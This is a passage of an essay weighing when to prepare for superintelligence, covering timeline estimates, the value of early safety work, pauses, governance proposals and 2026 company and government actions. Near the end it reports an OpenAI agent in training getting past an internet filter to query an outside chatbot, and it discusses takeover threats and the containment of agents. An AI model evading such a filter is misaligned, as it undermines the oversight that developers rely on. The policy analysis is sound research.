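Ord, in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), estimates about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, or a little over 4% a year, which is close to the second row. In the last row, even starting promptly is usually too late, so people who expect superintelligence that soon need a shorter plan. If they could do the most important work in two years, their chance of being unprepared would fall from 89% to 36%.

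An early start is worth more if preparation removes a lot of risk, and less if early work is likely to prove useless. Suppose that being prepared cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 10%, and that early work has an even chance of being useful. At 5% a year, starting now instead of in five years lowers the overall risk by

0.135 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.68 percentage points

With eight billion people alive, that saves about 54 million lives on average. At 1% a year, the reduction is 0.22 percentage points, or about 18 million lives. If the work costs $1 billion a year, and we count all of the first five years' spending as the cost of starting early, each life saved costs about $93 in the first case and $280 in the second. If preparation removed only a hundredth as much risk, the cost would rise to between $9,000 and $28,000 per life saved, still far less than rich countries often spend on safety.

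These invented numbers suggest that money is rarely a good reason to wait. Possible harm from starting now is a better reason, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. If starting now raised the yearly chance of arrival from 5% to 7.4%, people would be caught unready 54% of the time, the same as if they had waited five years to start.

### Is it too early to worry?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has landed yet and nothing useful could be done about crowding. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, later replied that AI developers are more like people who plan to move humanity to Mars without asking what anyone will breathe there.

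Russell's comparison is better, because companies are spending enormous sums on getting there. Settlers would also see overpopulation build up over decades and could respond as it happened, whereas a fast takeoff might leave no time to respond. But Ng was right that distance makes it hard to know what to work on, which lowers the chance in the calculation above that early work proves useful. The whole effort would be pointless only if the chance of arrival were very low. At one in ten thousand a year, for example, waiting five years adds only 0.05 percentage points to the chance of being caught unready.

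The philosopher Luciano Floridi objected on different grounds in his 2016 essay *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*. He thought truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that fear of them distracted people in comfortable societies from real evils. He compared warning that an ultraintelligent machine would be dangerous if it appeared to warning that we would be in trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared.

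The comparison works only if the two events are about equally unlikely. Few AI researchers would now say they are, and a conditional warning is useful whenever its condition has a real chance of coming true. Floridi's worry about distraction has held up better. Ministers have limited time, and few people understand AI well enough to regulate it, so work on superintelligence may leave them less time for fraud or biased software. The best way to limit this distraction is to begin with measures that are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. For example, a company that lets outsiders investigate its security failures makes today's products safer.

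### Near dates or distant ones

People who decide to prepare still have to choose which dates to prepare for. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that less likely, earlier dates may deserve more work than their probability suggests. If AI comes soon, only the people working now can help make it safe, whereas many more people will have had time to work on it if it comes late.

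His argument depends on diminishing returns. He thinks that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra researcher in the small group helps about a hundred times as much as one in the large group.

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. He compared the value of extra work on each by multiplying three ratios, using the median guesses of his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

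- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Work aimed at the near dates was 1.5 times as well directed, because researchers could see more clearly what they would need.
- The later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total before anyone needed the answer.

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work on near dates was about three times as valuable. This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later. In a second model he assumed the opposite, that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase until the deadline. A late deadline then no longer makes today's contribution less important. What counts is how much work each problem has already received, and his colleagues' median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much:

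0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this model, work on the later dates is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the near ones. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. His colleagues' guesses also varied widely. In the first model, their lowest guesses for all three ratios would make near-date work about an eighth as valuable as later work, and their highest would make it about 150 times as valuable.

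His "soon" ends in 2035, and forecasters now give that period much more probability than his colleagues did. If the two periods were equally likely and nothing else had changed, the first model would give 15 and the second 3, so both would favour near dates. But far more people now work on the near problem, which makes each extra person's work less valuable.

He also noticed that people might neglect the possibility that a singularity will come soon, because somebody who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision to prepare was sensible.

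A year earlier, Ord had argued for leaving detailed research until later. He wrote that people are nearsighted about time, and that a researcher who tackles a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or may solve something that others would have solved anyway with better tools. He therefore thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately as if done later. But recruiting people, training them and working out which problems matter could be worth ten times as much if done early, because the benefits grow with time.

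Ord acknowledged one reason to begin the research itself early. Some work has to be done in order, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and adding people can shorten it only so much. He was unsure how many years this work required. After writing the essay, he added Cotton-Barratt's argument as a second reason and said its effect could be large.

In 2014 Ord expected most of the danger to be 25 to 35 years away, and he planned accordingly. Twelve years have passed and forecasts now give earlier dates, so the period he set aside for detailed research may already have begun. The same reasoning that led him to favour recruitment then now favours more direct work. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* similarly concludes that donors should probably be spending more now.

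But slow projects still make sense under a wide range of dates. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from planning to real effect. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time. He suspects that the specialists already working on AI risk may be betting too heavily on early arrival.

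Slow projects also have to suit a world that will have changed by the time they finish. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies may have failed, and China may make its own advanced chips. People planning for 2035 should put less effort into winning over whoever is in charge now.

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* compares how much good would come from preventing an AI takeover if AI research were fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It rates the future highest if automation comes in 2035. Automation in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and automation in 2045 would give authoritarian governments more influence. The two contributors' estimates make the 2035 future 29% and 54% more valuable than the 2027 one. For someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one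 percentage point in the 2035 scenario, working on the 2027 scenario would therefore be better only if they could cut the risk by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

The note suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers can probably meet that condition, because they can start at once. Donors probably can't, since new organisations need years before they can spend large sums well. The note presents its numbers as guesses, and they don't account for how likely each date is. The division of labour it recommends is more convincing, because it depends mainly on how quickly different people can be useful.

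### If safety work goes faster later

The "safety windfall" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a reason to do safety work late. Häggström calls the paper an argument for "AI accelerationism". The paper may undermine Bostrom's own case for starting early.

Bostrom has weakened one part of his case for preparing early. If researchers learn more from a year with the real system than from five years without it, then technical work on guessed designs is worth less than he once suggested. But the model is about how quickly to build AGI, while his earlier argument was about when to begin preparing for it. Researchers can study safety without delaying AGI. If AGI is five years away anyway, five years of safety work causes no deaths through delay.

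The windfall also requires a pause, and early work becomes more important if the pause is short. Take again the scenario in which AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. At Bostrom's rates of progress, the risk at launch would be:

| Pause once AGI exists | Without early work | With five years of early work | Removed by early work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 39% | 11 points |
| 3.5 months | 35% | 27% | 8 points |
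| 1.3 years | 26% | 20% | 6 points |

If competition prevents a pause, nobody gets the windfall, and early work is the only protection left. Even a long pause requires preparation, which includes training researchers, securing the laboratory against theft of the system, and getting competitors to agree to wait. Bostrom's model therefore makes early preparation more about being able to use a short pause well than about solving alignment in advance.

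Bostrom also warns that the world could become more dangerous shortly before superintelligence arrives, for instance if near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons. He thinks deaths are more likely to rise suddenly at that point than to fall suddenly, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. It is an equally good reason to work on vaccines and detection now, so that developers don't have to launch a risky system to escape another danger.

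### What an aligned superintelligence could do for us

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could take over much of the remaining work, so some preparation would be wasted. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which is useful only briefly if AI is about to transform drug discovery. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion. They would still like a few people to study them.

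Other problems will arrive before any such help. The head of a state or company could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because a takeover is easier when powerful people assist it. Those people would then control any superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

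Some problems have to be dealt with before they arise. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space treaty has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years, so a poor new agreement could still be in force when companies begin to claim resources beyond Earth. Elections and appointments also take years, and no adviser, however clever, could quickly change who was in office when the intelligence explosion began.

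Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the wealth that superintelligence creates to a 20% chance of having all of it. Once one of them had won, it would have little reason to share. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but the winner would also be strong enough to break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard, and hope that AI can help.

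They suggest several preparations that governments and companies could begin now:

- Let civil servants who handle sensitive matters use the best AI models, since they often can't at present.
- Decide how an AI should act when its instructions conflict, for example if a president orders it to do something that may be unconstitutional.
- Agree in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers.
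- Work out what rights digital minds should have, if any.

An agreed sign would help because small steps rarely cause alarm. Everyone would also have to agree on how to measure it, or companies would dispute whether they had reached it. Anthropic's figure of 26%, for example, measures the work that Claude led, not the human labour that Claude replaced.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose slowing the intelligence explosion by starting it sooner. If researchers find software improvements now, AI will have fewer left to find later, and progress will be less extreme at its fastest. Altman used similar reasoning to defend early release. This could work, but people would give up time they are sure to have now for a slower pace later, and nobody knows how many improvements remain to be found.

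### What delay does to other dangers

Slowing AI down gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that a friendly superintelligence might remove. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, weighs these effects using the distinction between state risks and step risks from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

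McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He supposes that each year of alignment work lowers that risk by about one percentage point, so solving the whole problem would take about 50 years. For the other dangers, he uses Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk. Ord puts the risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 a century, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. Together, state risks add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, about 1/300 of what a year of alignment work removes.

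A very long delay would be safe if those were the only other dangers, but new technologies add more. Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made ones. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that hurrying might reduce the total risk if these dangers are larger than the risk from AI, or growing.

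His figures support a moderate delay more strongly than he suggests. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.08 points a year, roughly a twelfth of the one point he assumes a year of alignment work removes. Delay would add more risk than it removes only if the dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if alignment work were about twelve times slower than he assumes. Either is possible, since there is very little evidence for his estimate of one point a year.

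Delay has indirect effects too. Computers keep improving, so a long delay could put superintelligence within reach of small laboratories with no safety staff. A war during the delay could end the cooperation that makes caution possible. But McAleese thinks a delay might give people time to enhance human intelligence, which could help alignment research more than AI development.

Because these effects are so hard to add up, McAleese recommends actions that would probably help in any case. He lists safety research, work on other existential risks, keeping the peace, studying strategy and raising awareness. This is sensible, but he is too confident that safety research is unlikely to backfire, as training on human feedback shows. Raising awareness can also backfire, because a government that learns how powerful AI may become might decide to race.

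### Which measures suit which dates

Sorting measures by date makes the choice easier, because several of them help whether superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2045.

| Measure | If it comes within about three years | If it comes after 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and contain AI agents inside companies | Essential | Useful, though methods will need replacing |
| Give outside evaluators access, and act on what they find | Useful at once | Useful, with time to make it law |
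| Prepare vaccines and detect new diseases | Partly ready | Very useful |
| Agree on when a pause should begin | Useful if leaders act quickly | Useful, and easier to verify |
| Study the flaws of today's models | Very useful | Less useful if designs change |
| Train new researchers and found new fields | Mostly too late | Very useful |
| Negotiate treaties and build institutions | Only simple agreements | Very useful |

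The first four rows are the best place for a government to start, because it can justify them without settling the argument about dates. The last two are easy to postpone because they never look urgent, but a treaty that takes ten years will be ready by 2037 only if negotiators begin by 2027.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions its models require. Semafor reported that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

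The change makes sense because a company that stops alone, while a rival a few weeks behind carries on, barely delays superintelligence and may leave it to someone less careful. But if every company followed the same rule, no company in a close race would ever stop, and that is when a pause matters most. The change also supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about negotiating early, because promises become harder to keep as superintelligence gets closer.

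Companies did pause later in the year, mostly after something had gone wrong. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its newest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

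On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

These pauses showed that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice, which many people had doubted. But they were very short. Even at the fastest rate of safety progress in Bostrom's scenario, 70% a year, a two-week pause would lower a 20% risk only to about 19%. Pauses prompted by real failures also offer little protection against a danger that comes without a survivable warning.

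MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested that AI researchers form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They urged researchers to do this soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence over these companies once AI can do their jobs. In 2026 employees of AI companies wrote a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter puts less pressure on a company than a refusal to work, but it helps employees find out how many of their colleagues agree with them.

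Governments moved more slowly. On 25 September the United States announced regular talks with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it is useful no matter when a singularity might come, because each side could quickly learn that a dangerous event was an accident and not an attack.

Four days later President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Companies can take these steps quickly, and the steps would help whether the singularity is near or far off. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and no court can make a company act on what its auditor finds.
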